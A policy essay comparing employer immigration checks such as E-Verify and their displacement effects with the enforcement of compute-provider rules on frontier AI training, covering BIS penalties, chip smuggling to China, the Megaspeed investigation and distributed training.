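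The workload of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is growing. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the November rule also introduces licence requirements for five more countries. The administration has asked Congress for $301 million and 669 positions for enforcement in fiscal 2027, with 65 officials abroad. *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (Torres, 2026) puts the request for the whole bureau at $450 million, up from $235 million. GAO found that BIS had no long-term plan for how many staff it needed and had last attempted one for the whole bureau in 2016.

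Inspecting compute providers would add fairly little to enforcement spending. Suppose there are 50 worth inspecting, with ten inspectors working permanently at each of the five largest and a team of four visiting each of the others for two weeks a year. That would take about 58 inspectors. At BIS's current average of roughly $408,000 per enforcement position, they would cost about $24 million a year, less than a fifth of what ICE spent annually on worksite enforcement between 2009 and 2012. But the inspections would take up a fifth of BIS's present enforcement staff, who already have more cases than they can handle, and many of the inspectors would have to understand data centres.

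Regular inspections could still miss violations, since a well-financed front company could fool both the provider and the inspector. A provider that knowingly helps its customer evade the rules would probably be easier to catch.

### Fines for a rich company

The maximum civil penalty for breaking export rules is $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Penalties*. In February 2026 the chip equipment maker Applied Materials agreed to pay $252 million, the second-highest penalty BIS has ever imposed, for sending machines to a blacklisted Chinese customer through South Korea without a licence. The machines were worth $126 million, so the penalty was the maximum allowed (Bureau of Industry and Security's *Applied Materials to Pay $252 Million Penalty to BIS* (2026)).

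Other companies have received lighter penalties. Bosch paid $36 million over $72 million of sales to the Chinese company Huawei (Morales, 2026, *Bosch to pay $36 million penalty for $72 million in ‘illicit’ sales*). That penalty was a quarter of the maximum by the same measure.

The earlier example of a 10²⁶ FLOP training run, which cost the customer $174 million in rent, shows how much this difference matters. If the provider keeps 30 per cent of the rent as profit, it gains about $52 million:

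| Penalty | Amount | Chance of paying it needed to deter the provider |
|---|---|---|
| Half the transaction value, as with Bosch | $87 million | 60% |
| Twice the value, the current maximum | $348 million | 15% |
| Four times the value | $696 million | 7.5% |

The highest penalty comes from a bill described in the Office of Congressman Keith Self's *Congressman Keith Self Introduces Bill to Strengthen Enforcement of U.S. Export Control* (2025). The Commerce Department (2026) has also told Congress that the present limits are too low to deter violators. But by this calculation the current maximum would be enough for a regulator that inspects every provider, provided it actually imposes the maximum. (BIS might also count the price of the chips instead of the rent, which would make the penalty much larger.)

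The calculation leaves out some of what a provider can gain, because a cloud company that owns shares in its customer profits from the finished model as well as from the rent. A fine that is large compared with one contract may also be small compared with the company. Applied Materials' penalty, for example, was about 1 per cent of its annual sales. This is a reason to set the maximum fine as a share of turnover, as the EU's AI Act does.

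Fines also arrive late. Applied Materials shipped the machines in 2021 and 2022 and settled in 2026. A four-year delay after a forbidden training run would give the developer plenty of time to use the model and train its successors. A regulator would need some power to act within days, such as ordering the provider to suspend one customer during an investigation.

### Sanctions short of closure

No government is likely to shut down a company like Amazon's cloud business, because hospitals, banks and its own departments depend on it. The company knows this, so threatening to close it would deter nobody. BIS can already use several lesser sanctions, and a compute law could add others:

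- BIS can ban a company from taking part in US exports for a period. It gave Applied Materials a three-year ban but suspended it as long as the company pays and completes two audits of its export compliance, according to LexBlog.
- It can make it harder for a data centre abroad to buy more chips, as the November rule appears to threaten. This would hurt a growing cloud company without disconnecting its existing customers.
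- A new law could let a regulator stop a provider from accepting new customers above the compute threshold until it has corrected its checks.
- Courts can punish individuals. Criminal violations of export law carry up to 20 years in prison. Applied Materials no longer employs the executives and compliance staff responsible for its shipments.

The government could also stop buying from a provider, a sanction it already uses against employers, called *debarment*. This could be severe for a small cloud company, but it would be hard to carry out against Microsoft because the agencies that lost the service would probably object.

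### Keeping it up

BIS's large penalty totals make its recent record look steadier than it is, because one case can account for most of a year's total. Kessler told Congress that total penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. Sheppard Mullin's *More Guards, No Guides* puts the civil penalties BIS imposed in the first half of fiscal 2026 at about $258 million, of which $252 million came from Applied Materials.

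Two weeks after Kessler's testimony, Elizabeth Warren (2026), the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, gave a very different account in a letter to the Commerce Department. She wrote that BIS had added no companies to its Entity List, the blacklist that Applied Materials' customer was on, since 9 October 2025, compared with 465 entries added in 2023. It had also suspended a rule meant to stop listed companies from buying through firms they partly owned. Warren cited reports that the administration had blocked the listing of more than 100 companies considered security risks. She also accused it of favouring the United Arab Emirates, whose AI company G42 had gained licence-free access to advanced chips, after Emirati investments in Trump family businesses.

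Warren is a political opponent, and her letter does not prove that accusation. But the halt in listings is on the public record, and it is compatible with Kessler's figures because a government can impose record fines for old violations while doing less to prevent new ones.

Compute providers would be better placed than Nebraska's packers to resist inspections. They are among the richest companies in the world, their data centres bring construction jobs to many congressional districts, and federal agencies are their customers. Smith thinks big business has already "decisively won" on technology regulation under Trump. But a provider might have less to complain about. Vanguard took workers from a whole industry at once, whereas cutting off one developer would free chips for its competitors, who might welcome them.

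Congress could make inspections harder to abandon by requiring the regulator to inspect every large provider once a year and publish the number of inspections it completes. A fall in inspections like the one after 2019 would then be visible within a year and would break the law. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told a House subcommittee that fines would cover the cost of new BIS agents, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). They could in a year with a case as big as Applied Materials, but they would not have in 2024. Relying on fines also gives inspectors a reason to look for large, easy ones, as ICE seems to have done with electronic forms. A fixed annual fee from every provider above a certain size would be a steadier source of money. Raising $24 million from 50 providers would take $480,000 from each.

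## Where unauthorised work moves when employers are checked

An unauthorised worker who loses a job because of an audit still needs an income. Dolores Contreras, a seamstress, went from American Apparel to a sweatshop at half the pay, so the audit moved her work somewhere less visible instead of ending it. This is displacement, the shift of a forbidden activity from places inspectors check to places they don't. Her case can't show how common displacement is, and the best evidence on that comes from economists who studied states that made E-Verify compulsory, beginning with Arizona.

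### Arizona's law of 2007

The Legal Arizona Workers Act took effect on 1 January 2008, six months after the governor signed it. It required every employer in the state to check new hires with E-Verify. The state could suspend the business licence of an employer that knowingly hired an unauthorised worker, and revoke it after a second offence.

Arizona hardly used these penalties. *Did the 2007 Legal Arizona Workers Act Reduce the State's Unauthorized Immigrant Population?*, by Bohn, Lofstrom and Raphael, reports that prosecutors had brought cases against only three employers by April 2010, all in one county. Many employers complied anyway. Enrolment in E-Verify rose from fewer than 300 employers in March 2007 to more than 38,000 in January 2010. In the year to September 2009, employers used the system to check roughly half of the state's new hires.

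Bohn and colleagues estimated what would have happened without the law by building a "synthetic Arizona", a weighted average of other states. They chose the weights so that the average closely followed Arizona's population figures from 1998 to 2006, then compared the two in 2008 and 2009. The survey they used does not record legal status, so they studied Hispanic noncitizens, most of whom in Arizona were unauthorised. For this group, California made up three quarters of the synthetic state.

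Noncitizen Hispanics made up about 10 per cent of Arizona's population before the law. Their share then fell by 1.5 percentage points, or about 93,000 people, relative to the synthetic state. Bohn and colleagues repeated the comparison for 46 other states, as if each had passed the same law at the same time, and none had as large a fall.

The Public Policy Institute of California's *Lessons from the 2007 Legal Arizona Workers Act* reports a fall of 92,000, or 17 per cent, in unauthorised immigrants of working age. But 92,000 is 17 per cent of Arizona's noncitizen Hispanics of all ages, so "working age" is probably a mistake.

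The recession is the obvious rival explanation. Employment in Arizona fell by 3 per cent in 2008 and 8 per cent in 2009, and construction, which employed many unauthorised workers, nearly stopped. Bohn and colleagues reply that neighbouring areas lost jobs about as fast, both in construction and overall. They also found no clear fall among Hispanics who had become citizens, whom the law did not target. The share of rental homes that were empty rose by 5.6 percentage points relative to the comparison states, close to what they would expect if that many tenants had left.

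These checks make it hard to attribute the whole fall to the recession. They are less useful for separating this law's effect from the effects of Arizona's other measures against illegal immigration around the same time, which may also have persuaded people to leave or stay away.

The study also cannot show where the missing people were. Some left the United States, some moved to other states and some never came to Arizona. Even if the law had sent 112,000 immigrants (the study's highest estimate) to California, the foreign-born share of California's population would have risen only from 28.3 to 28.6 per cent. A large displacement from Arizona could therefore be almost undetectable in the state that received it.

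### From employee to contractor

Bohn and Lofstrom (2012), in *Employment Effects of State Legislation against the Hiring of Unauthorized Immigrant Workers*, used the same method to study the people who stayed, but looked only at noncitizen Hispanic men aged 16 to 60 with no education beyond high school. After the law, the share of these men in wage jobs fell by 11.4 percentage points relative to the comparison states. The share who were self-employed roughly doubled, rising by 8.3 points.

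Taken at face value, Bohn and Lofstrom's percentages, 11.4 for the loss of wage jobs and 8.3 for the gain in self-employment, suggest that self-employment replaced almost three quarters of the lost wage jobs. Their headcounts, a loss of 56,000 wage jobs and a gain of 25,000 self-employed workers, suggest less than half. But the headcounts do not seem to share a base. The 25,000 is 8.3 per cent of a workforce of 308,000, while 11.4 per cent of that workforce would be 35,000, not 56,000. The percentages are the better guide, though still a rough one, because each comes from a different mix of comparison states. When Bohn and Lofstrom used the same mix for both, each effect shrank by about a point and the ratio hardly changed.

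Departures from Arizona could also have raised the self-employment rate, because noncitizen Hispanics who had moved to other states were much less likely to be self-employed than those in Arizona. If 17 per cent of the men had left and none of them had been self-employed, the rate among those who stayed would have risen from 8 to 9.6 per cent without anyone changing jobs. The actual rate reached about 16 per cent, so most of the rise needs another explanation.

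The law left employers a way around the checks, because it did not count independent contractors as employees. A builder could tell a drywall installer to send invoices instead of filling in an I-9, and the installer could keep doing the same work for the same boss. If the boss still controls the work as an employer would, this is *misclassification*, and the worker can lose overtime pay and other legal protections. Bohn and Lofstrom cite fieldwork in New York City that found employers relabelling workers in this way, with unauthorised immigrants among those most at risk of such abuses.

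The survey data cannot show how much of the Arizona rise in self-employment was misclassification, because a relabelled employee, the owner of a real gardening business and a man who waits on a street corner for a day's work may all report being self-employed. Nationally, men in this position had a median income about 10 per cent lower than similar men in wage jobs. Their poverty rate was 27 per cent, compared with 18 per cent for the men in wage jobs, and fewer than one in five had health insurance.

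### Lower pay in eight states

Arizona could be a special case, so it helps to look at other states. *How Do E-Verify Mandates Affect Unauthorized Immigrant Workers?* (Orrenius and Zavodny, 2014) used survey data from 2002 to 2012 to study eight states that had required all employers to use E-Verify. It compared changes in each state after its mandate with changes in states that had none. Its stand-in for unauthorised workers was non-citizen Mexican immigrants with at most a high school diploma.

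Hourly pay for the men in this group fell by about 8 per cent. Men who had lived in the country for ten years or more lost about 14 per cent, while recent arrivals had no clear loss. Orrenius and Zavodny suggest that recent arrivals can more easily move to another state, whereas men with families and homes stay and accept lower pay.

They found no clear change in the men's employment or self-employment. The margin of error is consistent with a rise in self-employment of about two points, but not with one close to the eight points in Arizona. Either Arizona was unusual or one of the two methods is misleading.

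Lower pay could reflect displacement, with workers shut out of checked firms competing for jobs at unchecked ones, but it could also reflect workers staying where they are. E-Verify applies to new hires, so a man who has a job but would fail the check has good reason to stay, and his employer may realise that he will accept a smaller raise. The pay figures do not show which explanation is right. They also leave out the self-employed, so they would miss some of the loss if the mandates had pushed many men into poorly paid contracting.

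Women in the same group became about 3.5 percentage points more likely to work, although the evidence is weaker. Some may have taken jobs because their husbands were earning less. More than 6 per cent of the employed women worked in private homes, where E-Verify is unlikely to reach them. The economist Titus notes that many states exempt household services from their mandates.

### Small firms that do not check

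In *Employment Eligibility Verification Requirements and Local Labor Market Outcomes*, Ayromloo, Feigenberg and Lubotsky (2020) used government counts of E-Verify checks by county and firm size, which the earlier studies lacked. They obtained the counts through a freedom of information request and compared them with payroll records of new hires.

Small firms mostly ignored the mandates. In the first full year after a state passed one, the share of hires checked rose by 23 percentage points at firms with 20 or more employees and by 3 points at smaller firms. By 2015 larger firms across the country were checking over 40 per cent of hires and smaller ones about 6 per cent. A few states exempt the smallest firms, but most of the mandates eventually covered firms of every size. Ayromloo and colleagues think the gap exists partly because learning to use the system takes about as long for a firm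 that hires two people a year as for one that hires two hundred.

Hispanic employment on company payrolls fell by 9.4 per cent after a mandate, mainly at larger firms. Hiring and departures each fell by about 14 per cent, which supports the idea that many workers stayed in their jobs to avoid a new check.

To see whether work moved to small firms, Ayromloo and colleagues compared counties within the same state. Such counties share a law and much of the same economy, but those where big firms provide most of the jobs are more exposed to a mandate. Where a mandate effectively covered 10 per cent more of a county's jobs, Hispanic employment at small firms was nearly 4 per cent higher than it would otherwise have been. Small firms did not employ more Hispanic workers overall, so they seem to have cushioned the losses at large firms without making up for them.

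Some employers may have moved too. The number of workplaces fell by 1.6 per cent, and the loss was concentrated among those with at least 20 staff. The data do not show whether the missing workplaces closed, relocated or never opened.

The study is weakest where it links Hispanic workers to unauthorised ones. Payroll records do not include citizenship, so Ayromloo and colleagues used a survey and counted people as likely unauthorised if, among other things, they were not citizens and had not finished high school. Employment in this group fell by about 20 per cent. But the group made up only 17 per cent of Hispanic workers, so its losses would reduce total Hispanic employment by 3.4 per cent. The rest of the fall in Hispanic employment must have come from people the study classed as probably lawful. Some were surely unauthorised workers who had finished high school. Others may have been lawful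 workers whom nervous employers avoided, as GAO found in 1990.

### Why the studies disagree

| Likely unauthorised people | Arizona studies | Orrenius and Zavodny, eight states | Ayromloo and colleagues, all private-sector mandates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | Down about 17% | Not measured | No fall outside Arizona |
| Wage jobs | Men's rate down 11 points | No clear change | Number down about 20% |
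| Self-employment | Men's rate up 8 points | No clear change | No clear change |
| Pay | Not measured | Men's hourly pay down 8% | Annual wage income down 38% |

The two multi-state studies differ on jobs partly because one measures the employment rate and the other the number of jobs. If a worker loses a job and leaves the state, the number of jobs falls but the employment rate may not. Such departures cannot fully explain the difference, however, because Ayromloo and colleagues found no fall in population outside Arizona.

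A bigger reason is how each study handles trends. Orrenius and Zavodny assume each state was already following its own straight-line trend and measure departures from it. Ayromloo and colleagues object that if a mandate's effect grows each year, this method will count part of the effect as trend, so they estimate trends only from the years before the mandate. When they add ordinary trend lines to their main calculation, the fall in Hispanic employment shrinks from 9.4 to 3.7 per cent and is no longer statistically significant.

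The objection is sound in principle, but many mandates arrived around the time of the recession. A slump that was deeper and longer in some states could also look like an effect that grows each year. The size of the job losses is therefore quite uncertain.

The population results conflict as well. *Digital Enforcement* (Orrenius and Zavodny, 2017) found that in five of seven states with near-universal mandates, the unauthorised population, the unauthorised workforce or both were well below the level projected without a mandate. An earlier draft of *States Taking the Reins* (Ayromloo and colleagues, 2020) attributes such results to timing. The unauthorised population rose just after states passed mandates, so a study that measures change from the start of enforcement will begin at a high point and exaggerate the fall.

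The US Department of Labor (2026) reviewed that draft and rated its causal evidence as low, mainly because it did not adequately control for differences in age, ethnicity and sex between the groups it compared. That is a good reason for caution about the employment figures, but it matters less for the finding that small firms rarely check, which comes from a count of the checks.

### Subcontractors, cash and borrowed names

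A large firm can also stop being the employer by contracting out the work. If a shop hires a cleaning company instead of its own cleaners, the cleaning company fills in the cleaners' I-9 forms, and the shop breaks the law only if it knows the cleaners are unauthorised. In 2003 federal agents arrested about 250 cleaners at Walmart stores, most of whom worked for contractors. Walmart denied knowing the cleaners' status and paid $11 million in 2005 to settle the case.

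Firms can also get workers through a contractor or an agency that supplies temporary staff. An E-Verify mandate requires the contractor or agency to check those workers, but many cleaning and harvesting contractors are small, and small firms rarely check. None of these studies measured subcontracting directly, so some of the apparent shift from large firms to small ones could be large firms using the same labour through contractors.

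Cash work is even harder to measure. Payroll records miss it, while a household survey will include it if people answer honestly. If many workers had moved into cash jobs and reported them, the survey should have shown a smaller fall in Hispanic employment than the payroll records did. Instead it showed a fall of 13.7 per cent, against 9.4 per cent in the payroll records. Either few workers moved into cash jobs or, more likely, those who did don't report them to a government survey.

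Some of the adjustment may have gone unrecorded. Ayromloo and colleagues found that wage income among likely unauthorised people fell by 38 per cent, but their households' total income fell by only 6.5 per cent, which is not statistically distinguishable from no change. They infer that other household members earned more, which would also help to explain why so few families moved away. According to Bohn and Lofstrom, the Congressional Budget Office expected a nationwide mandate to lead to enough untaxed work to cost the government $17.3 billion over nine years.

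Street-corner day labour is the best-known kind of cash work, but day labourers made up only about 3 per cent of California's unauthorised workforce in one study that Bohn and Lofstrom cite. Most informal work happens out of sight, in workshops, kitchens and private homes.

Workers who borrow a real person's identity need not move at all, because E-Verify often passes them. Only the name on the payroll changes.

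### What determines displacement

The number of alternative employers matters most. An Arizona worker in 2009 with an invented Social Security number would fail E-Verify every time. Suppose that half of employers ran the check and the rest would have hired him. If he applied to three employers at random, he would have had an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one that did not check. If 95 per cent of employers had checked, his chance would have been 14 per cent. Checks by half of employers are therefore much less than half as effective as checks by nearly all of them.

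Displacement also depends on how easily a worker can move. A painter or gardener can work alone with a few tools, and construction and landscaping account for almost two thirds of self-employed noncitizen Hispanic men with little education. Slaughterhouse workers cannot do their job alone, so they have to find another plant, change trade or leave. Moving to another state is harder for people who have children in school or own a house. In Arizona, the population fall was largest among people aged 16 to 45, with no sign of a fall among those over 45.

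The alternative jobs also have to be ones that nobody checks. Operation Vanguard checked Nebraska's other meatpacking plants, but not its restaurants or building sites. The state mandates covered every industry, but they left out contractors and, in practice, most small firms.

Orrenius and Zavodny point out that once one state requires checks, a company with branches in several states may start checking in all of them, which would remove jobs for unauthorised workers even where no mandate applies. Bohn and Lofstrom expect that as more states adopt mandates, these workers will have fewer places to go and more of them will turn to informal work. A national mandate that still exempted contractors would therefore make that exemption more valuable to both workers and employers.

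## Where AI training could move when providers are checked

A worker who fails E-Verify can look for an employer that doesn't use it, become self-employed or leave the state. A developer that a compute provider turns away has similar options. As in hiring, displacement depends mainly on how many suppliers don't check and how easily and cheaply the customer can switch to one of them.

A worker who changes state has to move a household, but a developer can send its code and data to another country in a day or so. The obstacle is finding enough chips, because the 10²⁶ FLOP run in the worked example needs about 32,000 H100s for 90 days, and few buildings anywhere have that many to rent.

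Some developers would gain little by moving. OpenAI could rent chips in Malaysia, but it would still be a Californian company with duties under SB 53. Foreign companies, governments, and developers unknown to regulators would gain more.

Nearly all the evidence on displaced compute comes from US export controls, which have restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. These controls are an imperfect guide to a safety rule because they affect every buyer in a huge economy, and reselling smuggled chips is legal inside China. A rule on frontier training runs would affect only a few customers, so there would be much less demand for ways around it, although those customers would have plenty of money to spend.

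### Smuggled chips

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, has raised its estimates of AI chip smuggling into China. CNAS (2023) expected that smugglers could bring in thousands to tens of thousands of chips a year if they tried, and thought the number would ideally stay in the tens or hundreds. CNAS (2025) estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand were smuggled in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. At the median, smuggled chips provided a tenth of the training compute that China acquired that year.

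Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) extends the count to the end of 2025:

| | Median estimate | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Chips smuggled in 2024 | 169,000 | 66,000 to 440,000 |
| Chips smuggled in 2025 | 280,000 | 110,000 to 751,000 |
| Both years, in H100 equivalents | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The total would be about a third of China's compute and 3 per cent of the world's. It would be enough for 20 simultaneous training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP each, if somebody gathered the chips into clusters.

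Epoch AI estimated how many chips had been diverted to China in two ways. It first added up the diversions that prosecutors and journalists have alleged, equivalent to almost 300,000 H100s, then adjusted for false allegations, chips that never arrived and undetected cases. This gave a median of 530,000 H100 equivalents. It also estimated sales on China's grey market from reports of how many dealers there were and how much they sold, which gave a median of 700,000.

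This agreement offers only limited reassurance. The grey-market method borrows heavily from CNAS, so it doesn't independently check the CNAS figure. The other method assumes that about a quarter of diversion is detected, a guess Epoch AI based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Epoch AI considered rates from 10 to 80 per cent, and the same known cases imply eight times as many chips at 10 per cent as at 80. But even the low end of its chip estimate would be enough for nine runs.

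Most of the recorded deals are far too small for a frontier training run. One Chinese dealer told reporters that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described an order for 2,000. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, traced 50 shipments, worth $13.4 million in total, through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips in about six months. C4ADS thinks its findings almost certainly understate the trade.

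US prosecutors have uncovered bigger operations. In 2025 the Texas company Hao Global pleaded guilty in a case that Epoch AI estimates involved 1,776 H100s. Prosecutors brought two other cases that year, one over about 1,600 H100s and the other over 400 older chips. In 2026 the Justice Department indicted several employees of the server builder Supermicro, alleging that they diverted $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware to a front company that was sending it on to China. The only servers the indictment explicitly says reached China were worth $510 million and arrived in April and May 2025, but it also alleges that most of the front company's orders went there.

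Epoch AI estimates the hardware in the Supermicro case at 141,000 H100 equivalents. If the allegations are true, a few insiders diverted enough hardware for four frontier training runs. That would also weaken the argument that large firms cannot keep such secrets, since Supermicro is a large company and most of the staff who built and shipped the servers did not need to know where they would end up.

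Smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. Two of Epoch AI's cases imply a legal price of about $25,000 for an H100. At that price, 32,000 of them would cost $800 million from the manufacturer and $1.2 billion to $1.6 billion from smugglers. Only a government or a very large company could afford that, and it would still have to combine many deliveries without attracting attention. One smuggled order for 2,400 chips was big enough to trigger an inspection of the installation by Nvidia staff, though Epoch AI still counts those chips as diverted.

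The amount of smuggling seems to depend on the export rules. The Financial Times reported that more than $1 billion of AI chips entered China illegally between April and July 2025, after the United States restricted the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. In January 2026 BIS loosened the rules and began to consider, case by case, sales to China of the H200, which is about as fast as the H100 but has more memory. The seller must show that the sale will not reduce supply to American customers and that the Chinese buyer screens its own customers. Legal sales may well reduce smuggling, but a safety rule for American compute providers would not cover chips in China, whether they were smuggled or sold legally.

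### Data centres in third countries

A Chinese developer can also leave the chips abroad and rent them. IAPS cited reports that Chinese companies could be renting the equivalent of 670,000 H100s. That is almost exactly Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled chips, which excludes rented ones. Renting is much cheaper than smuggling because the customer pays an ordinary price and doesn't have to buy the hardware. Renting was also generally legal until November 2026.

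Identifying a data centre's customers is harder than finding the building. The New York Times' *Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* describes data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia that appeared to serve customers in China remotely. Reporters visited sites in four countries and interviewed more than 30 people to establish even that much. A regulator with access to the provider's customer files could have found out faster.

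The November rule restricts such rentals and requires a licence for sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because BIS sees a risk of diversion there. According to Morrison Foerster, qualifying companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt, though the exporter must report the sale. A qualifying American cloud company can therefore keep equipping its data centre in Malaysia with fewer formalities than a Malaysian company would face.

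Displacement may continue to the next country. India was on some of the smuggling routes that C4ADS traced but is not among the five. In July 2026 BIS allowed the United Arab Emirates government and certain companies to receive AI chips there without a licence, citing the country's commitment to preventing diversion.

The United States has one advantage over Arizona, which could not regulate employers in California. US export rules still apply to American chips in Malaysia or the Emirates, and the November rule already controls who can rent them there. Congress could use the same power to add a safety condition, although foreign governments might object to American inspectors checking compliance.

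### Resellers

Chips often pass through several companies before anyone uses them. In 2025 Singapore investigated a suspected fraud involving servers that had gone on to Malaysia. The minister K. Shanmugam said the servers might contain Nvidia chips and that the authorities did not know for certain whether Malaysia was their final destination (Fortune, 2025).

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, described the same difficulty to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. He accepted that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China, but said this happened after server builders had bought the chips and supplied the finished systems to data centres and cloud companies. "The challenge of knowing your end users is a real problem", he told the senators (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

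Nvidia has an obvious interest in placing the problem further down the chain, but the description fits the known cases. Its answer is Fleet Intelligence, a system that helps verify where a chip is and who has it. Huang conceded that some customers and countries may not accept it. If they don't, it will have the same weakness as voluntary E-Verify, because a buyer that plans to smuggle chips would be among the first to refuse. Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, also told the committee that "no company alone can stop smuggling".

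### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company and Nvidia partner, is the closest AI counterpart to an employer that knowingly hires unauthorised workers. US officials are investigating whether it diverted chips to China. Unlike the directors in Bellingham, nobody at Megaspeed has admitted anything, and the government announced no charges when it confirmed the investigation in November 2026.

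The company's ownership is disputed. According to Tom's Hardware, it grew out of a Chinese gaming business. *Cotton to Lutnick* (2025), a letter from Senator Tom Cotton's office, calls it a spin-off of 7Road, which it describes as a cloud company owned by the Chinese government. C4ADS found a network of ultimate owners who may have ties to China. A thorough know-your-customer check should have raised these questions before the first large sale.

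Between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs in hardware worth $4.6 billion. US officials noticed that these imports did not match the capacity of the data centres it had disclosed. The Express Tribune's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026) gives the government's account of what followed:

- The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024.
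- In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed.
- In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on a "no sell" list, and federal agents inspected the company in person and interviewed an executive.
- The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

The government has not said what its agents found. Megaspeed said in December 2025 that inspections by BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia over six months had found "no evidence" of violations, according to China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026). The criminal investigation makes it unlikely that BIS considered the matter closed, but it is not proof of guilt.

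Nvidia's own inspections are better documented. The company listed Megaspeed servers equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs, some 50,000 fewer than Megaspeed had imported. In November 2025 Nvidia told Bloomberg that everything was where it should be. A month later it said it had checked further warehouses that held the missing hardware, but did not say how many chips were in them. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that two of the eight data centre operators Nvidia said it had visited told Bloomberg they had no Megaspeed hardware. It also reports Bloomberg's finding that Nvidia told US officials Megaspeed had bought 50,000 fewer chips through hardware partners than it actually had.

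The low count may explain why Nvidia found nothing missing. If it compared the warehouses with a sales list that was 50,000 chips short, 86,000 chips would have looked like a full inventory. ICE auditors guard against a similar mistake by asking for the payroll as well as the I-9 forms. Customs records could provide a similar check on chip counts, because they do not depend on the seller's own count.

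Five months after Nvidia says it stopped all sales and shipments, Megaspeed was still bringing Nvidia chips into Malaysia. Trade records for November 2025 list no fewer than 17,544 GB300s, with a total value of roughly $787 million. Nvidia says Commerce has since let it send only parts and replacements. Megaspeed reportedly also bought from a server builder, so the imports do not prove that Nvidia broke its own ban. But they suggest that one supplier's ban is not enough when a customer can buy the same chips from another.

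At the December hearing, Huang said that Nvidia had found no proof of smuggling by Megaspeed and was still investigating. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) adds that "the company", presumably Megaspeed, had blocked some efforts to inspect shipments. Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections and has hired an American law firm to carry out a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). A Justice Department official told Newsweek that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

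If all of the missing chips are in China, they add the equivalent of about 111,000 H100s, enough for three frontier runs. Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none are. The New York Times found Megaspeed's Singapore office nearly empty, so the company may have had few employees who could have exposed a fraud. Whistleblowers are a much better safeguard at Microsoft or Google than at a small firm that owns billions of dollars of hardware.

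The case became political when Huang resigned on 12 November 2026 over links with a former Megaspeed executive. BIS released its rule on remote access four days later. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal. Nvidia's board reinstated Huang on 23 November, after President Trump had publicly called for his return. Trump also said Nvidia should continue its internal investigation of export compliance, according to Orton (2026), in *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused the Commerce Department of ignoring reports about Megaspeed.

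By then, the investigation was about two years old. A developer could complete eight 90-day training runs in that time.

### Privately owned clusters

A developer with its own chips does not need a provider. Google, Meta and SpaceX already train models this way, but they do so openly, and regulators can deal with them directly.

An unknown company would find it harder. Buying 32,000 H100s would cost about $800 million, compared with $174 million to rent them for 90 days, though the company could reuse or resell them. The chips, servers and cooling would draw roughly 45 megawatts. The chip seller, the builders and the electricity company would know about the project, even if none of them knew what it was for.

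Efficiency gains would make private clusters more practical. If the sixfold annual gain continued, training an equally capable model after two years would take only 890 chips, which would cost $22 million and draw little more than a megawatt. Many ordinary companies could afford that, and an electricity supplier would have no reason to find the power demand unusual.

### Several providers and distant sites

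A developer could instead divide its order so that no single provider sees a large customer. To stay below the BIS threshold everywhere, it would have to spread the 32,000 chips over about 43 providers, each of which would need a contract and could ask who is paying. BIS counts linked data centres together, but it is unclear whether one customer's training run would make different companies' sites count as linked.

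The slow connections between the sites are a bigger obstacle, because the chips in an ordinary training run have to exchange results often. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind published *DiLoCo*, a method in which each site trains its own copy of the model and the sites combine their results only occasionally. In a test with eight groups of chips, it matched ordinary training with 500 times less communication.

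Start-ups and volunteers have since trained real models over the internet. INTELLECT-1, which the start-up Prime Intellect released in 2024, has 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and learned from a trillion tokens, or pieces of text. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes one of the largest models trained this way, with 72 billion parameters and about 1.1 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, which gives these totals:

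| | FLOP | Compared with 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 6 × 10²² | 1/1,700 |
| Covenant-72B | 4.8 × 10²³ | 1/210 |

Developers therefore cannot yet hide a frontier run by distributing the training. But with sixfold efficiency gains each year, a run the size of Covenant-72B could produce a model as capable as today's 10²⁶ FLOP model in about three years, even if distributed projects never grew. It may take longer because distributed training loses some efficiency as the number of sites increases.

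Large companies already train models across several data centres, as Google said in 2023 it had done with Gemini Ultra. Google owned the sites and had very fast connections between them, so this isn't evidence that unrelated parties could do the same over rented lines. But it does mean that an inspector who looks at one building at a time could underestimate the size of a training run.

### Chips made in China

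China's own chips, mainly Huawei's Ascend line, are the one alternative beyond the reach of American rules. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year. The Ascend 910C has about four fifths of the H100's top speed, so 200,000 would equal about 160,000 H100s, enough for five frontier runs. Kessler had reason to present the controls as effective, so the true number may be higher.

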